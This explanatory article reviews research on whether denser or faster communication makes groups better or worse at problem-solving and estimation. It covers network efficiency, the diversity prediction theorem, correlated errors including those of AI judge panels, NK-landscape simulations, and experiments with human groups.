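# Does more communication make groups smarter, or more alike and more often wrong?

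## What communication bandwidth is and how a group can be smart

In the study of groups, communication bandwidth is how much information can pass between members per unit of time. Since the 1940s, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have asked whether more of it makes groups better at solving problems and judging facts, and they still disagree. Communication spreads good answers to people who lack them. It also makes people more alike, though better answers often come from comparing or combining different ideas.

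Part of the disagreement comes from two research traditions that had little contact for a long time, which Centola describes in *The network science of collective intelligence* (2022). Researchers on collective problem-solving study teams searching for a good solution, and typically treat communication as necessary. Researchers on "the wisdom of the crowd" study the average of many independent guesses, which is often closer to the truth than the individual guesses, and many of them treat communication as a threat to that accuracy. Both can be right, because they study different tasks and measure success differently.

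### Links, frequency, richness and relay

A group can raise its bandwidth in four ways. It can add links between people who never spoke before. It can have the same pairs talk more often, such as daily instead of monthly. It can put more into each message, such as a number along with the reasons for it and the method behind it. Or it can speed up relay, the passing on of what people have heard, which matters most when news has to go through several people.

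The effect of a new link depends on where it goes. A group of six has fifteen possible pairs, so it has fifteen links when everyone is linked to everyone else. Network density is the number of actual links divided by that maximum. The six could also be arranged in a line, with each person talking only to their immediate neighbors, or in a star, with one person in the middle and the other five talking only to that person.

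| Network of six | Links | Density | Average steps between two people | Longest path | Weight of the most influential member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 5 | 0.33 | 2.3 | 5 | 19% |
| Star | 5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 2 | 38% |
| Everyone linked | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17% |

The line and the star have the same density, but news takes five steps to get from one end of the line to the other, while nobody in the star is more than two steps from anyone else. The star is more efficient, meaning that information gets around in fewer steps. It is also centralised, since everything passes through a hub. More frequent contact and faster relay shorten the time each step takes but don't change any of the numbers in the table.

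The last column assumes that each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with the plain average of their own and the ones they can see. This is a simple case of the model of opinion formation in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024). The six people eventually agree on a weighted average of their starting estimates. In the star, the hub's first guess weighs three times as much as anyone else's.

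In the late 1940s, experimenters at MIT tested networks much like these drawings on real people, using measures of distance and centrality developed by the psychologist Alex Bavelas. Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, sat a hundred undergraduates, five at a time, around a partitioned table with slots for passing written notes. Each held a card with five symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that all five cards shared. On their fastest correct trial, groups in a wheel (the star, with five people) averaged 32 seconds and groups in a circle averaged 50. On the trial where they used the fewest messages, wheel groups needed eight and circle groups about twenty. Circle members made more mistakes, but they also corrected a larger share of them than members of any other pattern and liked their jobs better.

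That task only required collecting facts. Nobody had to invent anything, and anyone who had all the facts could see the answer. A network with a central hub suits such work. Leavitt worked out that six people need at least ten messages in any network, five to bring the facts together and five to send the answer out, so extra links can save time but can't lower that minimum. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) note in their review of later research, *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, that a network structure that helps with one task can hurt with another.

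### Four measures of success

The best member's answer counts when one success is enough, as in the search for a new drug. The average member's answer counts when people act on their own beliefs. When a chairman or a statistician collects the answers and uses only the mean or the majority vote, the error of that pooled answer counts. Speed also counts, since a decent answer today may be more useful than an excellent one next month.

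These measures can move in opposite directions in one conversation. Suppose one member has the right answer and the others are badly wrong, and after discussion they all settle on a mediocre answer. The average member's answer has improved, but the best member's has got worse. Whether the pooled answer improved depends on the size and direction of the original errors.

Pilgrim and Becker think this explains much of the conflict in the literature on estimates, because the same discussion could count as a success in one field and a failure in another. Research on advice-giving tends to measure individuals and finds that talking helps, while research on networks tends to measure the group's pooled answer and finds that talking can spread error.

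### Exploration, exploitation and rugged problems

The usual terms for discussing problems that take many attempts come from March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploration is trying new solutions whose value is unknown, and exploitation is using or refining the best known solution. A group needs both, but they compete for the same time and money. March expected organisations to drift towards exploitation because its returns come sooner and are more certain. A firm that grows skilled at an inferior method earns rewards for using it, becomes more skilled at it, and finds the alternatives less and less attractive.

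How much the drift hurts a group depends on the problem. Researchers picture the possible solutions as a landscape in which height represents quality. A smooth problem has one peak, and anyone who keeps making small improvements will reach it. A rugged problem has many peaks, most lower than the best one, and from the top of a low peak every small change makes the solution worse. Hemmatian and colleagues add a harder kind, the "needle", a lone peak on a flat plain where small changes give no clue to where the peak is.

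In a toy example of a rugged landscape, Ada and Ben each have a machine with three switches. The machine scores 6 with all switches off, 4 with one on, 5 with two on, and 9 with all three on. Ada has none on and Ben has two. If Ben sees Ada's higher score and copies her settings, both get stuck, because flipping any single switch from there lowers the score to 4. If Ben hears nothing for one more round, Ben flips the last switch and scores 9, and Ada can copy that. Early contact raises the pair's average score at first but leaves them with a worse final result. This is premature convergence, in which a group settles on one answer before better ones have turned up. If the score were simply the number of switches on, copying would have done no harm, since both could have reached the top score from any starting point.

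March simulated a larger version of the same trap, in which an organisation of 50 people faces 30 yes-or-no facts about the world. The people start with random beliefs, and the organisation's official doctrine, called the "code", starts out blank. In each round, the code shifts towards the majority view of the members who are right about more facts than it is. Each member also adopts the code's view, with some fixed probability, on any fact where the two disagree. That probability is in effect the bandwidth from the organisation to its members. Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops.

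The organisation ended up knowing more when its members learned slowly from the code. The code is usually closer to the truth than the average member, so a member gains by adopting it quickly. But the code can only learn from people who deviate from it, and fast learners soon stop deviating. Results were best by far when the code learned quickly from members and they learned slowly from it, so the outcome depended on which way information moved fast as well as on the total amount.

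The model is biased towards this result because its members never observe the world. All the organisation's knowledge comes from their random initial beliefs, and a correct belief that everyone has dropped never comes back. Real people can run another experiment and may rediscover it, so evidence from real groups is needed to show how much slow communication helps them.

### What happens to an average when people grow alike

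Estimates of a number allow more exact treatment. Call the error of an estimate its distance from the truth, and square it so that overshooting and undershooting both count as bad. Then, for any set of estimates whatever:

squared error of the average = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean, so it measures how much people differ. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, call this identity the diversity prediction theorem and credit it to the social scientist Scott Page and, in machine learning, to Krogh and Vedelsby. It is a rearrangement of the definition of variance, and *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that it holds whether or not the estimates are independent.

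Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 60, 80 and 130. They then talk, and the table shows two ways the conversation might go.

| Estimates | Average | Squared error of the average | Average squared individual error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 60, 80, 130 | 90 | 100 | 966.7 | 866.7 |
| After: 85, 90, 95 | 90 | 100 | 116.7 | 16.7 |
| After, differently: 75, 80, 85 | 80 | 400 | 416.7 | 16.7 |

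In the middle row, diversity has fallen from 866.7 to 16.7. The average individual error has fallen by the same amount, from 966.7 to 116.7, so the pooled error is still 100. In the bottom row, the group has lost just as much diversity, but its average has moved towards the low guessers and the pooled error has quadrupled. The pooled error therefore depends on where the average moves, and losing diversity does not by itself raise it.

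More variance does not by itself make a group more accurate, though people often conclude that it does because variance enters the theorem with a minus sign. Variance and average individual error do not change independently. If the three guesses are spread out to 30, 90 and 150, the variance rises to 2,400, the average individual error rises to 2,500, and the pooled error is still 100. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes Page for arguing from large diversity to small error, and *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) reduces the theorem's guarantee to the fact that the pooled error is never larger than the average individual error.

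Even in the bottom row, the three people ended with less than half the individual error they started with. Pilgrim and Becker show why this is common. Subtracting the theorem's equation before discussion from the same equation after it shows that the change in individual error equals the change in pooled error plus the change in variance. Discussion usually narrows the spread of estimates, so the change in variance is usually negative, and individual error rises only if pooled error rises by more than variance falls. In the example, if the group came to complete agreement, its members would be less accurate on average than when they began only if they agreed on a number below about 69 or above 131.

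Pilgrim and Becker checked this against 2,236 trials from six published experiments. Variance fell in 90% of the trials. Where all members had the same number of links, people who changed their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in groups whose pooled answer got worse. In centralised groups whose pooled answer got worse, people who changed their estimates did not have this advantage, but they did no worse than chance.

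The communication network affects the group by moving its average estimate. In Pilgrim and Becker's model, the size of this shift, in standard deviations of the starting estimates, equals the unevenness of influence multiplied by the correlation between people's influence and their starting estimates. If all six people listen to each other equally, influence is even and the average cannot move. In the star, the average can move by up to 0.56 of a standard deviation toward the hub's starting estimate. That is good if the hub knows more than the others, but otherwise it could make the average either more or less accurate.

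### How many independent people a crowd is worth

The theorem describes one set of answers to one question. To know how reliable a group will be over many questions, one has to ask whether its members tend to make the same mistakes. They may have read the same newspaper, trained at the same school or listened to the same colleague. If each person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation r, then the average of n answers has an error variance of

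σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

This is σ²/n when r = 0, so errors cancel as the crowd grows, and σ² when r = 1, so the crowd is only as good as one person. For 100 people and r = 0.2, the variance is 0.208σ², about the same as for 4.8 independent people. Adding more people would help little, because the equivalent number of independent people is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.2, ten people are equivalent to 3.6 independent people, and a million are equivalent to no more than five.

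Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI models used as judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that adding more judges would not raise this above about 2.6. The sixth through ninth judges together added 0.22 of a vote. On two of the three datasets the best single judge clearly beat the panel, and on the third the panel led by a negligible 0.2 percentage points.

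A group like this can also mislead whoever relies on it, because averaging makes its verdicts steadier but leaves them almost as biased as one judge's. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) separates the lasting biases that judges share from the random noise in each judgment. Averaging twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 judges with independent biases would, but it cuts noise to 0.29 of one judge's.

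An increase in r after a discussion doesn't always mean that the group's answer has become worse, though. Suppose six people with independent errors all adopt the group's plain average. Their errors now have a correlation of 1, but each person's error variance has fallen to σ²/6 and the pooled answer is unchanged. In the star, the six also come to agree, but on an average that gives the hub 38% of the weight. The variance of that answer is 0.22σ², the same as for the plain average of 4.6 independent people. Routing everything through one person therefore loses the equivalent of nearly one and a half of the six members, unless that person was better informed than the rest.

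## A simulation in which well-connected groups do worse in the long run

March's model favored slow learning partly because nobody in it could discover anything new. Lazer and Friedman (2005) presented a different simulation in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, and published the final version in 2007 as *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*. Their agents could keep trying new solutions for as long as the simulation ran, but groups that communicated quickly still finished with worse solutions than groups that communicated slowly.

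### Building a problem with false peaks

The agents work on an NK problem, a kind of puzzle that the biologist Stuart Kauffman devised to study evolution. A solution consists of N yes-or-no choices, so there are 2^N possible solutions. The value of each choice also depends on K of the other choices. For every combination of answers to a choice and those K others, the computer draws a random value between 0 and 1. A solution's score is the average value of its N choices.

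Fontanari and Rodrigues (2015), in *Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems*, give a small example with four yes-or-no choices (N = 4), in which the payoff for each choice depends on that choice and the next two (K = 2), going round in a circle. In the solution no, yes, yes, no, or 0110, the first choice and the next two form the pattern 0-1-1, which has a randomly assigned payoff of 0.3. The other three patterns, 1-1-0, 1-0-0 and 0-0-1, have payoffs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The score is the average of the four payoffs, 0.275. Switching the first choice to yes changes three of the four patterns, which replaces three of the four payoffs with unrelated random numbers.

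With K = 0, the same switch would have changed only one payoff, so each choice could be settled without regard to the others. In general, one switch redraws K + 1 of the N payoffs, so the scores of two solutions that differ in one choice have a correlation of 1 − (K + 1)/N. As K grows, this correlation falls, and more solutions become peaks, which no single switch can improve. Reia, Herrmann and Fontanari (2016), in *Impact of centrality on cooperative processes*, counted the peaks in 100 random problems with N = 16 at each of three values of K. The last row of the table comes from a formula for the most rugged case.

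| K (with N = 16) | Correlation between neighboring solutions | Average number of peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 84 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 665 |
| 15 | 0 | about 3,855 |

Only one peak in each problem is the best solution, and the rest are false peaks.

### A hundred agents with one rule

Lazer and Friedman used 100 agents and a moderately rugged problem. Each agent starts with a random solution and, in every round, looks at the agents it is linked to. If the best of them has a higher score than its own, the agent copies that neighbor's whole solution. Otherwise it switches one of its own choices at random and keeps the change only if its score goes up. The group's result is the average score of its members.

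The two extreme networks were a line and a group in which everyone is linked to everyone. A line of 100 agents has 99 links, and information takes 34 steps on average to get from one agent to another. The fully linked group has 4,950 links, and information takes one step.

Efficient networks had higher average scores than poorly connected ones early on, but lower scores at the end. More frequent communication over a given network also raised early scores and lowered final ones. At intermediate times, groups with a moderate number of links did best, because sparse groups had not yet spread their good solutions and dense groups had already stopped finding new ones. In the 2005 title, the hare is the efficient network and the tortoise is the poorly connected one.

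Much of this follows from the rule. Suppose there are 20 choices and all the agents act at the same moment. In the fully linked group, 99 agents see somebody doing better in the first round, and they all copy the same solution. The group then improves that solution quickly, since 100 agents are testing 20 possible changes and will rarely miss the best one. But about four in five of them are repeating somebody else's test, and nobody is exploring other solutions. An agent in the line sees at most two neighbors and has roughly a one-in-three chance of being the best of the three, so about 34 agents keep their own solutions in the first round and work on those.

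Both groups end in agreement. An agent with a better neighbor always copies, so the search can stop only when everyone has the same score and no single change improves it. Because no agent's score ever falls, that final score is also the best that anyone found. The group arranged in a line loses its variety too, but its members climb more hills first. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found this loss of variety in a similar model with 100 agents, which they ran 1,000 times. When agents in a fully linked group copied its best members, the number of distinct solutions fell to one, and on rugged problems the group got stuck on a false peak.

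It is harder to say how much worse the fast groups do, because Lazer and Friedman rescaled the scores. They divided each score by the best possible one and raised the result to the eighth power. Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan (2023) did the same in *Network Structure shapes the Impact of Diversity in Collective Learning*, explaining that most solutions to an NK problem otherwise have similar scores. On this scale, a solution 90% as good as the best scores 0.43, and one 80% as good scores 0.17. The rescaling doesn't affect what the agents do, because it doesn't change which solutions are better. But it makes the gap between two groups look larger, so the gap means less to anyone who would be content with a solution 90% as good as the best.

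### Five shops and three activities

An example with five shops, caught in the same kind of trap as Ada and Ben, shows where the fully linked group stops searching. Each shop can set up a website, a packing room and a courier contract. A shop with none of these earns 5, a shop with one or two earns 3, and a shop with all three earns 10. In NK terms, N is 3 and K is 2, though the payoffs are chosen by hand. Shop 1 has none, while shops 2 to 5 each have a website and a packing room but no courier contract.

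If every shop can see every other, shops 2 to 5 all notice in the first round that shop 1 earns more. Each of them is one step away from earning 10, but they close their websites and packing rooms to copy shop 1, and everyone earns 5. In the second round nobody sees a better shop, so each tries adding one activity, earns 3 and gives it up. The same happens in every later round, so no shop ever earns 10.

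If the shops are in a line instead, only shop 2 can see shop 1 in round 1, and it copies shop 1. Shops 3, 4 and 5 see no shop doing better, so each tries one change at random, with a one-in-three chance of picking the courier. If all three fail, shop 3 copies shop 2 in round 2 while shops 4 and 5 try again. If they fail too, only shop 5 is still trying in round 3. The table shows a run in which the first five tries fail and the sixth succeeds.

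| Round | Earnings in the line (shops 1 to 5) | Average in the line | Average when fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 5 |

The group arranged in a line gets up to six tries before the inferior solution has reached everyone, so its chance of finding the courier is 1 − (2/3)^6, or 91%. The fully linked group gets no tries, but if its members had waited one round before looking at each other's solutions, they would have had four tries and an 80% chance.

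The starting positions favor the line. If shop 5 had started with all three activities, the fully linked group would have copied it in one round, while the line would have needed four.

### What the result depends on

Lazer and Friedman's result may disappear if any of five conditions in their model fails: the problem is rugged, agents search locally by making one change at a time, they copy whole solutions, they copy the best solution they can see, and the group has time to keep searching after the early leader has stalled.

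A shop that could set up all three activities at once, instead of searching locally, would get from 5 to 10 whatever its neighbors did. Copying whole solutions matters because the copier jumps from one hill to another without trying anything in between. Reia and colleagues point out that the search in Lazer and Friedman's model can therefore get stuck permanently. In Reia and colleagues' own model, agents copy one differing choice at a time and also make random changes that lower their scores, so they can leave a false peak.

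The result can reverse when agents learn differently. Efficient networks do better in Barkoczi and Galesic's model if agents copy the most common solution among their contacts, and in Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson's *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) if agents mostly use their neighbors' skills to improve their own solutions. Efficient networks also did better in Mason and Watts's experiment with human players.

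The result also depends on a copied solution being worth as much to the copier as to the agent who found it. Baumann and colleagues relaxed this condition by dividing 1,000 agents into as many as 20 types with different skills, each with its own payoffs. On rugged problems, mixed groups finished below uniform groups when agents had four links on average, and above them when agents had forty. A solution that is a false peak for one type may be partway up a slope for another, so an agent who copies a stalled colleague's solution can sometimes keep improving it. Extra links hurt only the uniform groups, so they may be less of a risk for a team of specialists.

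### Harder problems and larger groups

With identical agents and the least rugged problem (K = 0), every group in Baumann and colleagues' simulations found the best solution, and denser groups found it sooner. On a more rugged problem, with 15 choices and K = 7, the groups' final average fell as links were added and was lowest when everyone was linked.

Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf (2014), in *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving*, kept Lazer and Friedman's 100 agents and ran them on problems with 20 choices and every value of K from 0 to 19. For each value they generated 100 problems, ran each 100 times, and counted how often at least one agent found the best solution. In the long run the line beat the fully linked group on problems of intermediate difficulty. The difference shrank towards zero as problems got easier or harder, and it followed a similar curve when the agents had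 to plan the shortest route through up to 20 cities. On the hardest NK problems, an agent can't infer anything from a good solution about the ones next to it, so it hardly matters whose solution the agent starts from. Because this measure doesn't use the stretched scores, it is good evidence that the line's advantage is real. It also ignores how long the search took, so it doesn't show that dense groups are faster at first on easy problems.

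The arrangement of links can matter as well as their number. Reia and colleagues gave each of 16 agents exactly three links and arranged them in four ways, with the average path between agents ranging from 2.2 to 3.87 steps. The arrangement made no visible difference when K was 0. When K was 7, the group with the shortest paths did worst. The group that did best was the one most clearly divided into clusters, and its average path was 3.35 steps, somewhat shorter than the longest. Clusters may help because one can get stuck without the others getting stuck too.

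Group size also matters. Fontanari and Rodrigues placed agents on a ring and varied how many neighbors each could see, on a problem with 12 choices and 52 false peaks. On average, half of an agent's moves were attempts to imitate, and it copied one choice at a time, as in Reia's model. They counted the total moves all the agents made before one found the best solution. Agents working alone needed about 4,500 moves in total, whether there was one or a few dozen.

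In groups of fewer than about ten, linking everyone to everyone gave the fastest search, even on this rugged problem. In groups of roughly 20 to 2,000, agents with more than 15 links did much worse than agents who ignored each other, and removing links helped a lot. Dense links became useful again beyond 4,096 agents, the number of possible solutions, because somebody was likely to start close to the answer. A star network also did well in small groups but failed above about 30 agents, probably because a hub on a false peak quickly drew everyone else towards it.

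Small groups probably escape false peaks because their agents sometimes make changes that lower their scores. In a group of five, all the agents may leave a false peak at about the same time, and then nobody is left there for them to copy. In a group of 200, at least one agent is nearly always still there, and the others return by copying it because it has the highest score they can see.

If that is right, the safety of small groups depends on whether their agents accept a worse solution for a while. Lazer and Friedman's agents never do, and neither did the five shops, which got stuck immediately. The 16 agents in Akçakır and colleagues' model never do either. When they could only copy, agents linked in a line did better than a fully linked group, and adding links at random lowered the average result. The fully linked copiers' best solution was worse than that of agents working alone, but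 their average solution was better.

Group size can also have the opposite effect. *Group problem solving* (2024), by Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, simulates agents who choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs. Over 2,000 rounds, performance fell steadily as density rose only in groups of up to eight, while larger groups did best at a density of about 35%. There is no group size below which extra links are safe in all of these models.

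## Experiments with people that disagree, and what separates them

Simulated agents follow the rule their programmer gives them. People may ignore a better colleague, copy a worse one or try something on a whim, so simulations alone can't settle whether extra links hurt real groups. Several researchers have therefore tested networks of volunteers on problems with false peaks, with conflicting results. Efficient networks did better in a large experiment from 2012, but inefficient networks did better in every trial of one from 2020.

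### Guessing a number

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, ran a guessing game with 679 students in 56 groups. Each player guessed a number between 0 and 100, and a hidden formula converted it to a score. Players then saw the guesses and scores of the people they were linked to, and guessed again.

*Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2005), an earlier conference paper, gives results for each network. Groups had 5 to 18 members and played 15 rounds. The computer added noise to every score, typically about 5 points on a scale of 50, so nobody knew exactly how good a guess was. Some groups were fully linked. The others had about 1.3 links per member, arranged as a lattice (a ring with a few extra links between near neighbors), a small-world network (a ring with a few long-distance shortcuts) or a random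 network. The table shows the share of players close to the highest peak, averaged over the rounds.

| Network | Average steps between two people | Near the top, one peak | Near the top, three peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully linked | 1 | 82% | 53% |
| Small-world | 2.61 | 80% | 67% |
| Random | 2.57 | 77% | 40% |
| Lattice | 3.08 | 66% | 43% |

When the problem had one peak, links did no harm, and the slowest network did worst. When it had three peaks, the small-world groups did best. Their first player reached the highest peak after 3.5 rounds on average, compared with 5.1 rounds in the fully linked groups.

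This is weaker support for slow networks than it may look. The fully linked groups came second on the harder problem, ahead of two networks that passed information along much more slowly. The random and small-world networks had the same number of links and almost the same average path length, yet their results were 27 percentage points apart, so path length can't explain why the small-world groups did well. The problem was also tiny, since twelve people guessing fifteen times make 180 guesses, more than the 101 whole numbers there were to try.

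Mason and colleagues concluded in 2008 that cliques of near neighbors help when a problem rewards broad exploration, and long-range links help when it doesn't. They also found that people in a group converged on similar solutions even when a different one was equally good.

### Searching a map

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 web experiments with groups of 16. Players searched a grid of 100 by 100 squares, each with its own payoff. Akçakır and colleagues, who reused the method for their simulations, explain that the payoffs are generated by placing a single smooth hill at random and then adding layers of computer-generated noise, which create many smaller bumps. Before the noise is added, the hill falls to half its height about two squares from the summit, so only 13 of the 10,000 squares are worth at least half the maximum.

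Each player had three neighbors and could copy their solutions. The eight networks had the same number of links, arranged differently. Groups that shared information did better on average than people exploring independently, as Mason and Watts had expected. But efficient networks also did better than inefficient ones, although the simulations had predicted the opposite for a landscape like this one.

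Mason and Watts attribute this to the players' decisions about when to explore, which the network influenced. According to Barkoczi and Galesic, players in the efficient networks explored more than those in the inefficient ones. If fast communication had made people stop searching and converge too early, players in the efficient networks should have explored less.

In a workshop talk about experiments of this kind, Mason (2011) described a social dilemma in which each player gains by exploiting solutions that others have found, while the group gains if players explore. Groups did best in decentralised networks in those experiments, and the best-placed member of a hierarchy did only about as well as an average member of a decentralised network. This may not hold everywhere, since the working paper *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation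 problems* reports gains from centralisation when links run both ways, but not in one-way networks with a core and a periphery.

### Choosing variables for a statistical model

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, recruited 180 people with statistical training for what they advertised as a data science competition. Each of the eight trials compared two groups of the same size, with ten people per group in seven trials and twenty in one. One group was fully linked, while players in the other were arranged in a ring and saw the two nearest people on each side. Both groups had the same data and the same set of starting solutions.

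The task was to decide which of 11 or 14 variables to put in a model that predicted, for example, a company's weekly sales. Players tried to minimise the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and charges for every variable:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates, n is the number of observations and L measures how well the model fits them. With 1,000 observations, each additional variable adds a penalty of 6.9 points, so it has to improve the fit by more than that to be worth including. To create false peaks, the experimenters mixed each variable with the next one on the list, so that adding a variable might help only if its partner was already in the model. This gave 9 to 16 peaks among 2,048 or 16,384 possible models.

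In each of 15 one-minute rounds, a player could add or drop one variable, or replace the whole model with a neighbor's better one. These rules were nearly the same as those Lazer and Friedman gave their simulated agents, and the results closely matched the simulation. After the first round, the fully linked groups' average was 69% better than the ring's, because 64% of their members had copied the best model available. By the last round, the ring had both a better average and a better top model in all eight trials. If the two networks were equally good, one or the other would win all eight trials about once in 128 times.

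The ring groups' best models were on average 20% better than the fully linked groups', on a scale where 0 is the groups' average starting point and 1 is the best possible model. Four ring groups found the best possible model, but no fully linked group did. By the end, 84% of the people on the ring had a better model than anyone in the matching fully linked group had found.

People in the two networks explored equally often, but the ring groups tried 36% more distinct models because their members were searching from different places. Members of the fully linked groups must often have repeated one another's tests, as Lazer and Friedman's agents did.

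Everyone also saw four models a round in either network. People on the ring could see four, so the screen showed members of the fully linked groups only their teammates' top four. Those four were much the same for everybody in a fully linked group, and that was enough to reproduce the harm.

The result is consistent across all eight trials, but the trials covered a narrow range of problems. Brackbill and Centola list only three data sets in their supplement. Five trials used the same sales data with the columns shuffled, and all four discoveries of the best possible model came from those five.

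The other weakness is that the software left people little room to behave differently from the simulated agents. If a change made a person's model worse, the program restored the old one, and it let people copy a neighbor's model only when that model was better. Nobody could accept a worse solution temporarily to reach a better one later. Brackbill and Centola chose these rules because they wanted to study workplaces that demand constant improvement, and they report that adding random moves to a simulation of the task did not change the pattern. Still, the experiment is better evidence about what happens to people under these rules than about whether people would follow them on their own.

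### Small steps and long jumps

One explanation for the conflict is the kind of problem players had to solve. Derex and Boyd, whose own experiment used a task that has to be solved in stages, pointed out in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016) that Mason and Watts's players could reach any point in one jump. Copying therefore didn't commit players to a false peak, because they could leave it for any other square on the map in the next round. And since the true summit was so narrow, somebody had to land close to it before fast links could help bring the others over.

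In the data science competition, players could change many variables at once only by copying someone else's model. A player who copied gave up a starting point that might have taken several rounds to build, and could return to it only by changing one variable at a time. If the copied model was a false peak, meaning that it wasn't the best possible model but any single change would lower its score, the player couldn't return at all, because the program would undo the first step.

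The guessing game fits this explanation less well. Players could also type any number, but the fully linked groups still did worse than the small-world groups when there were three peaks. Freedom to jump to any answer evidently doesn't guarantee that more links are better. But the fully linked groups did beat the other two sparse networks, so this is only a partial counterexample.

The shape of Mason and Watts's landscape probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Barkoczi and Galesic ran simulations on it, as did Akçakır and colleagues, and both teams found that either kind of network could do better, depending on how the agents learned. In Akçakır and colleagues' simulations, though, agents searched nearby squares and could travel far only by copying, so those simulations don't test Derex and Boyd's objection. Testing it would require an experiment that keeps the task and the networks fixed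 and changes only how far people may move in one turn. Until then, the explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differ in many other ways.

### Following the best or following the majority

Barkoczi and Galesic attribute the difference to whom people copy. In their simulations, each of 100 agents looks at three randomly chosen contacts. Under one rule, it considers the solution of the best of the three, and under the other, the most common solution among them, or none if all three differ. The agent switches only if that solution is better than its own, and otherwise tries one small change to its own.

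Agents that copy the majority are much slower to pick up a new solution than agents that copy the best. Suppose a share q of an agent's contacts have the best solution available, and the agent looks at three of them. An agent that copies the best needs at least one of the three to have it, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)³. An agent that copies the majority needs at least two, which has probability 3q² − 2q³.

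| Share of contacts with the solution | Chance of noticing it when following the best | Chance when following the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% |

At the start, when nearly everyone has a different solution, majority followers hardly ever copy and explore instead, so a false peak spreads slowly even if everyone is linked to everyone else. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* quotes Barkoczi as saying that following the best is a fast strategy that suits a slow network, while the slower strategy of following the majority suits a fast network.

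The simulations support this. Across ten networks, the correlation between the longest path in a network and the group's average performance was 0.83 when agents followed the best and −0.77 when they followed the majority. On rugged problems, following the majority also gave better final results than following the best in every network. Under both rules, agents who looked at three contacts ended up with better solutions than those who looked at nine, because a small sample often misses the current leader.

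The players in the two experiments do seem to have differed in the way this explanation requires. Mason and Watts's players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbors shared, which Barkoczi and Galesic take as a sign of something like the majority rule. In the competition, the screen showed people which models scored higher, and most members of the fully linked groups went straight to the highest-scoring one.

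But neither experiment assigned people a rule, and Barkoczi and Galesic say they don't know exactly what Mason and Watts's players were doing. People tend to gather where payoffs are high, so a player who copies two neighbors on the same good square may be following the crowd or may want the payoff. The claim that the rule reverses the effect of the network comes from simulation, and the experiments provide only circumstantial evidence for it.

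### Copying a solution or borrowing a skill

In all the models so far, people pass finished solutions along their links. Akçakır and colleagues think this leaves out the most useful thing colleagues do for one another. When Einstein was stuck in 1905, he went to a friend, Michele Besso. Besso had no theory of relativity for him to copy, but Einstein came away with one of the physicist Ernst Mach's ideas, which let him finish his own theory.

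The five shops from the last section show the difference between copying and collaborating. Shop 1 had none of the three activities, and the others lacked only a courier contract. Suppose the owner of shop 1 used to drive a delivery van. A shop that copies shop 1 closes its website and packing room and gets stuck earning 5. A shop that collaborates keeps both and asks shop 1's owner what to try next. The owner suggests a courier, and the shop earns 10. A link to shop 1 therefore hurts a shop that copies but helps one that collaborates, so when shops collaborate, it helps if all of them can reach shop 1.

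Akçakır and colleagues built this into a simulation with 16 agents on a landscape like Mason and Watts's. They gave every agent one of 100 skills at random, and labelled every square with one of the same skills. An agent knows the payoffs of the eight squares around it and of any square up to six units away that matches its skill. Similarly, a cardiologist might spot a heart problem from a few distant signs, while a specialist in digestion would have to work towards it step by step.

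On its turn, an agent collaborates with probability p and copies with probability 1 − p. An agent that copies moves to its best neighbor's square if that square is better than any it can see for itself. An agent that collaborates uses its neighbors' skills to see the matching squares within six units of its own position, then moves to the best square it knows about. The simulation stops after a full round in which no agent moves.

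Agents with more links get stuck less often, because a position counts as a dead end only if every visible square is lower, and links let an agent see more squares. Away from the edges of the map, 104 squares lie within six units of an agent, not counting the eight next to it, and each of the 100 skills reveals about one of them. An agent on its own therefore compares its position with about nine other squares, including the eight next to it. An agent in the middle of a line can ask two neighbors and compares about 11. In the fully linked group, an agent can ask 15 others, who have nearly as many different skills between them, and it compares about 23.

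The effect of the network depends on p. At p = 0, agents only copied, and the line did better than the fully linked group, as in Lazer and Friedman's model. At p = 1, agents only collaborated, and the fully linked group did better on both the best and the average result. Adding random links to a line also steadily raised the average result at p = 1. The advantage switched from the line to the fully linked group at some value of p in between.

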